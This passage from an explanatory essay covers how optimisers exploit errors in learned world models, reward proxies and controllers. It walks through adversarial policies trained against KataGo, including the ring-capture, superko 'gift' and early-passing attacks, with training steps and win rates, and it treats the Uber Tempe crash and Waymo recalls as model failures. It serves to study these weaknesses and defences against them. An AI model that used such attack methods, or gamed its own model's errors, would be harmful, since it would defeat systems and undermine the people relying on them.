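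Measuring δ also takes many trials. In a toy problem with 100 states and four actions, a formula from Zhu and colleagues implies that a developer would need about 400,000 trials of every action in every state, or 160 million in all, to be 95% sure that δ is at most 0.01. If the developer cannot visit a state, trials in other states cannot replace the missing ones unless some further assumption connects them.

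Kearns and Singh's planner doesn't rely on predictions about unfamiliar states. It counts a state as known once the agent has tried every action there often enough, and merges all other states into one that earns no reward and has no exit. Because rewards are never negative, this merging can only lower a policy's estimated value. Kearns and Singh prove that the planner can then find either a nearly optimal policy that stays among known states or a policy with a good chance of soon reaching an unknown one, where the agent can learn more. Counting visits is easy with 100 states, but when the states are camera images, the planner has to detect unfamiliar inputs instead. The method also treats reaching an unknown state as a chance to learn, which is dangerous if that state is a flood that destroys the car.

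In another respect δ is too pessimistic, because it treats all wrong states as equally wrong. Suppose a car will certainly be 10.00 metres along the road and the model predicts 10.01. If these count as separate states, δ is 1, even though the error may not affect any decision. In an environment without randomness, even one slightly wrong prediction makes δ equal to 1.

### Do planners run into these reversals?

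The theorem proves that a reversal exists, but an optimiser may never choose the policies involved, and the reversal may be too small to matter. The theorem also covers only finite problems, whereas robots and cars move through continuous states. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares the largest actual reversal with the tight formula's limit in a toy problem with three states and a horizon of 10. For one model with δ = 0.81, the largest reversal was 0.66 and the limit was 8.79. For another with a smaller δ of 0.64, the largest reversal was larger, at 4.35, and the limit was 8.52.

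Skalse and colleagues had already called their own definition "arguably too strict" and hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking". For example, a policy with a low predicted value and a high real value counts as part of a reversal, but an optimiser is unlikely to find it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a more practical test for rewards. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and requires the stated reward to correlate with the true reward in the situations that policy reaches. Hacking occurs when optimising the stated reward gives a worse true result than the base policy. This definition allows very large errors in situations the base policy rarely reaches, as long as the optimiser does not end up there.

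Learned models can rank policies well. Ariq and Ahmad trained 45 policies on each of two simulated tasks, a running cheetah and a walking figure, and compared a world model's ranking with the real one. The model ordered about 98% of pairs correctly for the cheetah and 90% for the walker. Much of its error on the walker was common to all the policies, so it cancelled out in comparisons between them. But choosing the model's top-ranked policy became riskier for the walker as the number of candidates grew. On a normalised scale, the average shortfall from the best candidate rose from 0.047 with 8 candidates to 0.083 with 32. For the cheetah, it stayed close to zero.

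Ariq and Ahmad also trained ten policies per task further against the fixed model. Average real returns fell, but so did the model's predicted returns, which the training was meant to raise. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about what a successful optimiser would find.

Models seem to rank plans less accurately when the plans are more alike or when a search has already selected them. In *MA-WAM* (2026), a world model compared eight-step plans that one policy had proposed from the same starting point. It put 58% to 74% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. In the robot-arm tests described earlier, where a search had picked many of the failed plans, the model did worse than guessing when it compared plans for the same task.

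Measuring a model's one-step accuracy is a poor substitute for testing how well it ranks plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of a world model, and the one with the lowest one-step error was the worst for long-horizon planning. The versions also differed in how much history they used, so the difference in planning may not have been due to accuracy.

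Zhu and colleagues check one decision at a time, so the model doesn't have to be right about everything. They accept a proposed policy only if its predicted advantage over a reference policy is larger than the possible errors in the two policies' predicted values combined. If the model predicts an advantage of 5, and its values could be wrong by 2 for the proposal and 1 for the reference, the proposal is at least 2 better. A proposal that fails the check may still be good, but it needs more evidence first. On three tests of calling software functions correctly, a language model with 8 billion parameters averaged 63% success by itself, 51% when it always followed its world model, and 92% when it used this kind of check. Confirming an advantage half as large takes about four times as many trials.

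## Can a weaker opponent beat a stronger system with unfamiliar play?

In a two-player game the opponent chooses half the moves, so a weaker player might win by steering towards positions that the stronger one misjudges. Chess players tried this against computers for decades. Older chess programs looked only a limited number of moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a fairly crude formula. A human could lock the pawns together, so that nothing happened within those moves, and slowly prepare an attack behind them. Garry Kasparov won a game this way against the program X3D Fritz in 2003. But the strategy stopped working as programs searched deeper and evaluated locked positions better. In 2006 Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2.

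The most famous human win over a strong program in the board game Go came in March 2016, when Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, faced DeepMind's AlphaGo. AlphaGo won the first three games. In the fourth, Lee seemed to be behind when he played a move that, by AlphaGo's estimate, a human had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing. AlphaGo answered badly and lost. Fortune (2016) reports that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's founder, called the loss a valuable learning tool. Lee had no way to bring about the same mistake again, and he lost the fifth game.

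### How a Go program judges a position

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, which stays on the board as long as at least one point next to it is empty. When the opponent fills the last empty point, the whole group is removed. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces is normally safe for the rest of the game, because the opponent would have to fill both at once.

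KataGo, which the programmer David Wu published in 2019, is the strongest open-source Go program. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each possible next move, called the policy, and an estimate of the chance of winning, called the value. KataGo uses both to search ahead before it moves. It follows a line of play from the current position, and at each step it picks the move with the highest

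average value + α × policy × √(visits to the position − 1) / (1 + visits to the move)

where α is a constant and the value is that of the player whose turn it is. When the line reaches a position that is new to the search, the network evaluates it and KataGo updates the averages along the line. This counts as one visit. After a set number of visits, KataGo normally plays the move it has visited most.

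The second term of the formula favours moves that have a high policy probability and that the search has hardly examined. A move with a low policy probability may go untried for a long time. Suppose α is 1, the favourite move has an average value of 0.60, and an untried move starts at 0.50 with a policy probability of 0.01%. The search will not try the untried move until the position has had about a million visits. More search can correct the network's errors, but only slowly when the network has given a good move a very low probability.

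KataGo learned by playing against itself. After each batch of games, the training procedure adjusted the network to predict which moves the search had preferred and who had won. This took the equivalent of more than 15,000 days, or about 40 years, on one V100 GPU. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, estimate that a version from late 2023 is superhuman with only 64 visits per move.

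In ordinary play, even the best human needs a handicap against KataGo. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in July 2026 with two extra stones. *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), from the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞, reports that the handicap in the deciding game was worth 18.5 points and gave Shin an estimated 99% chance of winning at the start. Shin had five hours to think, while KataGo had to play each move within 20 seconds.

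### Training an attacker

An adversarial policy is a policy that someone has trained to make one particular opponent fail, without needing to play well in general. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained such policies against KataGo. They could run a copy of KataGo's network on any position, but their method did not use the numbers inside it. The copy stayed fixed throughout, and the attacker could make only legal moves. They proceeded as follows:

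1. Give the attacker a random network, so that it starts out knowing nothing about Go.
2. Let it play an early, weak version of KataGo, and train it only on its own turns.
3. Let the attacker search ahead before each move, using its own network for its own turns and KataGo's network for KataGo's replies.
4. Whenever it wins often enough, switch to a later version of KataGo or give KataGo more search.

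The third step differs most from self-play, in which a program plans as if its opponent evaluates positions the same way it does. The attacker instead plans with a model of its victim and searches for moves that lead the victim to make mistakes.

The first attacker beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search, after training with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It left stray stones in areas that KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed too early, which let the attacker end the game, because a Go game ends when both players pass. Human players would agree that the stray stones were hopeless and remove them, and KataGo would win. Under the computer rules used in these games, the stones stayed, so KataGo got no points for those areas.

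Wang and colleagues reply to the suspicion that KataGo was only following human custom by saying that they had switched off its options for human-style play and that the games used rules that were among the most common in its training. The weakness was easy to repair. They stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 of its next games. So they trained another attacker against the repaired program.

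### Capturing a ring of stones

The new attacker found what Wang and colleagues call the cyclic attack. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, shows how it unfolds:

1. The attacker builds a group of stones that KataGo then surrounds.
2. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The attacker surrounds the ring from the outside.
4. The attacker fills the last empty points next to the ring, and the whole ring comes off the board.

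KataGo misses many chances to save the ring. For most of the game it estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and that estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search helps KataGo defend itself, but ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The attacker's win rate at that level was measured over only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. The attacker used 600 visits per move, and searching more did not help it. Training it took 2,223 GPU days, about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

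The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it plays Go badly. When Wang and colleagues put it on a public Go server for a month, even novices beat it. The attacker therefore doesn't beat KataGo by playing better Go.

KataGo applies the rules of Go exactly, so every position in its search is one that the moves would really produce. In the terms of the previous section, its transition error δ is zero. But a game can last hundreds of moves, and the search usually stops long before the end. KataGo then relies on the network's learned estimate of who is winning, and it loses because this estimate treats a doomed ring as safe. A planner with a perfect model of the next step can therefore still choose badly if it has to guess the value of the positions where its search stops.

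The reason the network misjudges rings is less clear. KataGo's developer suggested, as Tseng and colleagues report, that the network may judge a group's safety with a local calculation that doesn't carry over to larger groups. For example, a calculation that passes information from each stone to the next could count the same empty points twice when the stones form a ring. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two boards that differed by a single stone, so that the ring was closed on one and open on the other. The activity was similar up to a late layer and then differed strongly in a few places, which locates the failure but doesn't explain it.

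Self-play probably preserves the mistake. If both copies of the program evaluate a ring as safe, neither tries to capture it, so the training games seldom show what happens when someone does. Although each copy plays to win, actual self-play covers only the positions that the copies' own moves lead to. It therefore lacks the guarantee of idealised versions, which provably lead to play that no opponent can exploit.

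### A trick that people can learn

The trained attacker did poorly against programs it had not trained on. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Its search still predicted the replies KataGo would make, so its predictions were often wrong. Even these few wins are unexpected, because the attacker loses to novices.

The idea behind the attack transferred much better. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert who co-wrote the paper, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone else, without computer help. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine extra stones, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move.

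Other people have since beaten several more programs this way. Two of the vulnerable programs, FineArt and Golaxy, are closed, so outsiders cannot run their networks freely. Wang and colleagues needed a copy of one program to discover the trick, but a person who has learned it can use it against programs they have no copy of.

### Repairs that worked until the next attack

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a ring attack was already under way. By May 2023 this had made KataGo almost immune to the original attacker, which at its lowest point won none of 50 games. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU days, and it won again with a slightly different ring.

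Tseng and colleagues attacked two later versions, which had trained more than twice as much on such positions. The table combines these results with a figure from *Adversarial policies in Go* for the December 2023 version at 65,536 visits.

| KataGo version | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the repair | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 47% |
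| December 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |

Each repaired version still lost a large share of its games to some new attacker. The May 2024 version did so even after training on positions from both attacks on its predecessor. Changes in the share of games lost from one version to the next don't show a trend, because the attackers had different amounts of training.

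The gift attack relies on the "superko" rule rather than on rings. Most rule sets include this rule, which forbids any move that would repeat an earlier board position. As *Beyond the Board* (2024) explains, the attacker sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly plays a stone that lets the attacker capture two. KataGo can't recapture, because that would repeat an earlier position. The attacker then takes the key point and revives a group that had seemed dead.

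This mistake is odd because KataGo's network receives an input that marks the moves superko forbids. A likely reason is that the rule almost never affects who wins. Similar shapes turn up in ordinary games, where the gift is harmless, so the network may have learned that the shape is safe without learning the rare exception where the order of moves matters. The trap is only a few moves deep, so extra search avoids it more easily than it avoids the ring attack.

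Developers can add an attack to the training data only after it has been found. Tseng and colleagues therefore tried to anticipate new attacks by running nine rounds of attack and repair themselves. In each round, they trained KataGo until it stopped improving against the latest attacker, with 18% of its games against that attacker and the rest against itself. They then trained the attacker against the repaired version. With 256 visits, each new version soon beat the attacker it had trained against more than 95% of the time. But the final attacker still won 42% of games against the final version at 65,536 visits.

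They also trained an attacker that had never played any of the versions in between. It won 81% of games against the final version at 512 visits, also by capturing a ring, and took less than 5% of the computing used to train the defender. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and further training did not help. *Iterated adversarial training* describes another attacker whose win rate similarly fell from 91.5% at 512 visits to 5% at 4,096. That attacker passed on its first few turns. When KataGo played White, it could have won immediately by passing too, because White gets bonus points for moving second, but a default setting prevented this. Changing the setting defeats the attacker.

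So the nine rounds made KataGo harder to beat when it searched a lot, at least for attackers with a modest budget. Whether a 4% win rate counts as a defeat depends on what is at stake. A tournament player would be happy to win 96% of games. But if each loss were a car crash, an opponent who could try 100 times would have about a 98% chance of causing at least one.

### A different kind of network

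As far as anyone knows, the first programs beaten by the ring attack also all used convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbouring patches of the board. If that design caused the weakness, a transformer might avoid it, because transformers can relate distant points on the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer-based Go program from scratch by self-play. *Adversarial policies in Go* rates the program just below superhuman at 32,768 visits, and the program won two of three games against professionals.

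The transformer lost 78% of its games to a retrained ring attacker, even with 65,536 visits. With 512 visits, it also lost 2.5% to the original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo. It misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11, so convolution can't be the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, but they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

Adding transformer layers to a convolutional network seems to help somewhat. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested this design on 24 recorded games of the ring attack, and the measured chance of a successful attack fell from 70% to 24%. But the recorded attacks were against another network. Each repaired version of KataGo also did well against old attacks, and the weakness reappeared only when someone trained a new attacker against it.

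### KataGo since May 2024

KataGo has changed a good deal since those tests. Its news page records the first of a larger series of networks on 2 May 2024. According to the release notes (KataGo, 2025), version 1.16.0 began storing the predicted result of every move the search considers, for use in future training. It also added a setting that makes the search properly examine both passing and playing on when a pass would end the game, the choice that the passing attack exploited. The notes do not mention rings.

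In 2026 KataGo released networks based on transformers. AI Sensei, a company that analyses players' games, says they play significantly better at the same speed and misread fewer complicated fights. This should help in some ring positions, but Tseng and colleagues' transformer also lost to the ring attack, and earlier gains in KataGo's general strength did not remove the weakness. It is still unclear how well the new networks resist an attacker trained against them. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's developer lists circular groups among the things Go programs still struggle with.

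### Why the attackers could win again and again

An attacker with a copy of KataGo is like the opponent in the diagonal argument, who runs the predictor before choosing each bit, though no proof guaranteed success in Go. Go is too complex for perfect play, so KataGo was bound to have weaknesses, but they might have been too hard to find or too rare to reach with legal moves. The defeats were reliable because the attacker searched for a long time against a victim that could not adapt.

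During training, the attacker could lose as many games as computing time allowed and learn from each one, while the victim's network stayed frozen. A person who lost a ring this way would probably look out for it in the next game, but a frozen network makes the same kind of mistake in the thousandth game as in the first. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program that kept updating while attackers probed it might be safer, but they did not test one.

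The weakness also had to persist when the position changed slightly. Lee's winning move depended on one particular position, which AlphaGo could avoid by accident in the next game. A ring can arise almost anywhere on the board, so opening differently does not protect KataGo. Rings also vary in size, the stones they enclose and the number of empty points around them. Humans see these as variations on one idea, and novices can learn to defend against all of them. KataGo's networks learned to handle the variants in their training data but still failed on others.

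Developers may still be able to repair the weakness permanently. Wang and colleagues found that the attacker needed more computing for each extra point of win rate against a repaired KataGo than against the original, so a lot more training of this kind might make successful attacks impractical. The bottleneck is finding enough different attacks. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defences. Another approach is to train the system against a varied population of opponents instead of copies of itself, which has produced strong players of other games. Tseng and colleagues consider this promising, but they did not try it in Go.

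Adversarial policies are older than the attacks on KataGo. In 2020 Adam Gleave and colleagues trained them against simulated humanoid robots that had learned by self-play to compete in simple physical contests. In one contest, where a robot had to run past a blocker, the attacking blocker collapsed into a strange posture on the ground, and the runner often fell over too. The Go results gave much less reason to hope that more capable systems would be harder to upset. The robots had performed below human level, and an attacker could win by provoking small changes in their movements. Timbers and colleagues independently trained attackers against a copy of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor. Wang and colleagues report that these attackers won 90% of games when the program did not search and 65% when it used 800 visits, at which they estimate it plays at least as well as a top-200 professional.

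Strange play achieves much less without this preparation. Wang and colleagues also wrote several simple attacks by hand. One attack, playing White, won almost half its games against KataGo, but none worked well once KataGo could no longer pass too early. People had been playing against KataGo and analysing games with it since 2019, and must have tried many odd moves. Go programmers also knew that such networks could misjudge ring-shaped groups. Yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had used either weakness to win games before they trained an attacker to look for weaknesses.

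## What happens when a controller meets conditions its model left out?

Most controllers never face an opponent who has studied them. But every model leaves something out, so a thermostat, an autopilot or a self-driving car still has to work in conditions that its model describes only roughly. The harm from an omission depends largely on how often the controller measures the effects of its actions.

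### Correcting along the way

Suppose a car drives along the crown of a road that slopes down on both sides, so that a car that drifts off the crown tends to drift further. Let x be the car's distance from the crown in metres, and u the correction from the steering over one step. The distance one step later is

x′ = ax + u

In the model, a = 1.2, so any drift grows by 20% per step. The controller therefore sets u = −1.2x, which should bring the car back to the crown in a single step.

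Suppose the road is steeper than the model assumes, and a is really 1.5. A controller with feedback measures x again at every step and applies its rule to the new value. Each step changes the distance from x to 1.5x − 1.2x = 0.3x, so a car that starts 1 metre off the crown is within a centimetre of it after four steps.

An open-loop planner uses the same model but fixes all its corrections at the start. The model predicts that a first correction of −1.2 metres will put the car exactly on the crown, so the plan contains no further corrections. But the car ends the first step 0.3 metres off, and this error then grows by half at every step. After ten steps the car is about 11.5 metres from the crown, which is off most roads.

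Feedback has limits too. If a is 2.3, the distance becomes 1.1x at each step, and an error of 1 metre grows to 2.6 metres in ten steps. The rule works for any a between 0.2 and 2.2. A controller can often work with a wrong model as long as the model's error stays below a threshold. Such an error only slows the car's return to the crown, while a larger one makes the drift grow without end.

Feedback can also correct for some effects that the model leaves out. Suppose a is 1.2, as in the model, but a crosswind pushes the car 10 cm sideways in each step. With feedback, the car stays about 10 cm off the crown, whereas the fixed plan leaves it 2.6 metres off after ten steps.

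A delay does more harm than the wind. If the position sensor reports one step late, each correction is based on where the car was one step earlier. The car then swings from side to side by about 10% more each step, even though a is exactly right. A gentler rule, u = −0.6x, would keep the car stable despite the delay, but only if a is below 1.6.

Many planners with learned world models use feedback by planning several steps ahead, carrying out the first action, then planning again from the new state. This doesn't help if the first mistake is too large to correct. The car in the first section began braking 50 metres from a lorry when it needed 90, so it would have hit the lorry however often it measured its speed on the way.

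### Optimal controllers without a margin

A controller's stability margin is the amount of error it can tolerate. The gain margin, for example, is its tolerance for error in how strongly the controls act. With a = 1.2, the car on the sloping road returns to the crown as long as the steering has between 17% and 183% of the effect assumed in the model.

By the 1970s engineers could calculate, for any linear model, the controller that minimises the expected sum of squared errors and control effort. If this controller can measure the system's whole state, it is guaranteed to stay stable whenever the controls have more than half of their assumed effect. Usually the measurements are noisy and incomplete, so the controller has to work from an estimate. The standard method of estimation is the Kalman filter, which combines the model's prediction with each new measurement. The filter is also optimal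 for the model, but combining it with the optimal controller does not guarantee a robust system.

John Doyle showed in 1978 that the combination has no guaranteed margin. His example has only two state variables and two settings. One setting is the penalty on errors relative to control effort, and the other is the strength of random disturbances relative to measurement noise. With both settings at 1, the system becomes unstable if the controls act about 6% more strongly than the model assumes. With both at 10,000, an excess of 0.01% is enough. Engineers had often raised these settings because they believed this made a controller less sensitive to errors.

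The result means that optimality for a model is no evidence of robustness, because the cost function doesn't reward a controller for working on a slightly different system. Not every such controller is fragile, but designers have to check the margin of each design separately.

### Adapting to a disturbance

Another approach is an adaptive controller, which learns the right settings as it runs by adjusting them to reduce the difference between the system's output and the output the designer wants. By 1980 control theorists had proved several such methods stable, but the proofs assumed that the designer knew a good deal about the system's structure, including a limit on its complexity.

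In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) simulated an adaptive controller whose design ignored part of the system it controlled. The main part of the system responded over about a second, and the ignored part responded about fifteen times as fast. They set a constant target for the output and added a steady ripple a quarter of the target's size. The output seemed to settle down, apart from the ripple, but the strength of the feedback kept drifting upwards until the whole system became unstable.

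In the simple model, the corrective feedback can be as strong as you like without making the system unstable. With the fast part included, the limit is about 17, and the controller started at 0.65. The feedback drifted toward that limit because the rule for adjusting it multiplies the error by the measured output and adds up the results. Both contained the same ripple, and the square of a ripple is never negative, so the adjustments accumulated instead of cancelling out. A smaller disturbance only postpones the failure, and halving it makes the system last about four times as long. If the settings had been fixed, the same ripple could not have made the system unstable.

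Rohrs and colleagues concluded that nobody could use the existing methods "with confidence" in practical designs. One reply was that a controller learns too little from a constant target and should stop adapting when it has one. Later designs have done better. In flight tests on a small drone, one adaptive controller stayed stable when researchers deliberately added dynamics like those in the 1983 example. But an MIT thesis, *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, describes practically meaningful margins for adaptive systems as a problem that had been open since the early 1980s. It offers a solution for linear systems whose whole state the controller can measure, a condition that a car in traffic does not meet.

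### The crash in Tempe

A self-driving system can fail to recognise what is in front of it, fail to predict what will happen next, or fail to fall back on a safe action when it is unsure. All three happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's records. The table gives the main changes listed in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

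| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
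| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman when the car was more than 100 metres away, but the software never labelled her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The wrong labels then spoiled the predictions. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the record of her past positions, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted, the software assigned her the usual goal for that type of object, which was to travel along the lane. The predictions made little use of her actual movement across the road. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 48 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres within the software's braking limits. A prediction based on her movement so far might have been enough to save her, even without a correct label.

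The fallback also failed. The software registered an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding it would have required harder braking than the software allowed. The software then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because false alarms might cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. After the delay, it was designed to brake as hard as allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. That was no longer possible, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. The only remaining safeguard was the human operator, who was looking at a phone until about a second before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

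The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety procedures among the contributing factors. Someone walking a bicycle across a road at night isn't a strange sight to a human driver, so the crash is weak evidence of how systems cope with truly unfamiliar events. It is better evidence of what happens when designers leave out something ordinary and rely on a fallback that doesn't work. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as allowed even when it can't avoid a collision.

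### Floods, cones and dark signals

Waymo's driverless cars had driven more than 100 million miles by the end of 2025. Recall notices and hearings record only what went wrong, so they show where failures occur but not how often the cars handle difficult conditions well.

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove on into it, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a notice Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator. A better detector of unfamiliar conditions would not have helped, because the car had already detected the water. The same day, Waymo began keeping its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, while it worked on a permanent repair.

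The cause is less clear for closed freeway lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past signs for closed ramps into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. According to the notice, this happened because the software failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. If the second explanation is right, the software may have detected the cones but wrongly rated the closed lane as the lower risk.

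Waymo's June update addressed both possibilities. It improved recognition, raised the priority of construction zones, and made the cars slow down whenever they detected they might be in one. The autumn entries described in the first section came after this repair. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that California's freeway ban took effect on 11 November, and that the state cited repeated entries into active construction zones despite corrective action, as well as a car that tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. The failures came back after each repair, as KataGo's did, perhaps because closures can look different each time.

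The San Francisco power cut of December 2025, described in the first section, overloaded the fallback that Waymo's cars used at dark traffic signals, which was to ask a human for confirmation. According to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, more than 1,500 cars stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, some of which may have involved the same car.

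Remote helpers are a good fallback as long as cars need help at different times. Suppose 1,000 cars each request help once every ten hours, and each request takes two minutes to handle. Ten helpers can handle 300 requests an hour, three times the 100 they receive. If a power cut makes every car request help once an hour, 1,000 requests arrive each hour and the backlog grows by 700 an hour. Waymo has not disclosed its actual ratio of helpers to cars. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted in Fortune (2025), called the episode an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars.

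Waymo can now notify its whole fleet of a regional power cut, so cars cross dark traffic signals without requesting confirmation. This removes the bottleneck, but also a check the company had added as a precaution.

### When the controller changes what it controls

A car's predictions don't change a flood, but people often respond to a controller, and their response can make its model wrong. For example, after the lender in the first section favoured applicants in Oxford shoes, everyone soon wore them.

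Economists know this problem as the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who set it out in 1976. For years, inflation and unemployment had seemed to move in opposite directions, which suggested that a government could buy lower unemployment with higher inflation. Suppose that unemployment is 6% when inflation is what people expect, and falls by half a point for each point of inflation above that. One reason might be that firms mistake a general rise in prices for higher demand for their own goods, and hire more workers. If people have always expected inflation of 2%, past data will fit the line

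unemployment = 7 − 0.5 × inflation

A government that wants 4% unemployment sees from the line that it needs 6% inflation. This works in the first year. Then people come to expect 6% inflation and build it into wages and prices, and unemployment returns to 6% while inflation stays at 6%. If people always expect last year's inflation, holding unemployment at 4% would require 10% inflation the next year and 14% the year after.

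This is concept shift, as described in the first section, because the same inflation now goes with a different level of unemployment, and the policy itself caused the shift. More data from the earlier period would only have made the government more confident in the line. Lucas wanted economists to model how people form expectations and make decisions, hoping that these would stay the same when policy changed. Several countries had high inflation and high unemployment together in the 1970s, which fits his argument, but oil prices also rose sharply, so it was not a clean test. A government also can't use the critique to predict how large or how fast the change will be.

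*Performative Prediction*, a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and three colleagues, gives a condition under which a model can stabilize even though people react to its predictions. Suppose an app forecasts the journey time on a road, and drivers avoid the road when the forecast is long. The developer retrains the model after each round, so each new forecast equals the last actual time. If the actual time in minutes is 60 minus half the forecast, a forecast of 40 turns out to be correct. Starting from a forecast of 42, the actual times are 39, 40.5, 39.75 and so on, approaching 40.

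Suppose drivers react three times as strongly, so the actual time is 100 minus 1.5 times the forecast. A forecast of 40 would still come true. But starting from a forecast of 42, the times go to 37, 44.5, 33.25 and 50.1, and the swings keep growing. As with the car on the sloping road, an error dies out if each step multiplies it by a factor less than 1 in size, and grows if the factor is more than 1 in size.

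The general theorem says that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

sensitivity × smoothness / curvature < 1

Sensitivity is the most the data's distribution can move per unit of change in the model's parameters. Smoothness is the fastest rate at which the slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change. Curvature is the slowest rate at which that slope rises as the parameters move away from their best values. The app uses squared error as its loss, so smoothness equals curvature and the condition is that sensitivity is below 1. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most the ratio on the left. That ratio is 0.5 in the first version of the app and 1.5 in the second.

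Perdomo and colleagues also simulated loan applicants who changed their data to get better scores. Retraining settled only when the applicants reacted weakly. This condition is hard to check in practice, because a developer seldom knows how strongly people will react to a model nobody has used yet. Large neural networks also generally lack the curvature the theorem requires, and without it retraining can fail to settle even when people react very little.

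A stable model may still cause harm. If a lender charges higher interest to people it expects to default, the extra cost may push some of them into default. The data would then match the forecast, so retraining would not change the model.

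## Which designs limit the damage, and what do they cost?

The planners that exploited their models all treated every prediction as accurate. The most direct remedy is to make a planner rely less on its model's predictions where they are likely to be wrong.

### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

A pessimistic planner lowers the predicted reward r for each state and action to

r − λu

where u is an estimate of the model's error there and λ sets how heavily it counts.

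In the earlier example of the optimiser's curse, a worthless unfamiliar option with an estimate of 2.5 beat a good familiar one with an estimate of 1.32. The standard deviation of the error was 1 for the unfamiliar option and 0.1 for the familiar one. If λ is 2, the familiar option scores 1.32 − 0.2 = 1.12 and the unfamiliar one scores 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, so the optimiser chooses correctly. But if the system puts the unfamiliar option's standard deviation at 0.3 instead of 1, that option scores 1.9 and wins again. Correcting for that mistake would take a λ of about 6, which would also rule out many new options that are better.

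Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, proved what the penalty achieves if u is never smaller than the model's true error and λ is large enough. Let P be the total penalty a policy collects in the model. The policy's real value then differs from its predicted value by at most P. Its penalised value, which is the predicted value minus P, is therefore never above the real value and never more than 2P below it. It follows that the policy with the highest penalised value is really worth at least

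(real value of any other policy) − 2 × (that policy's total penalty)

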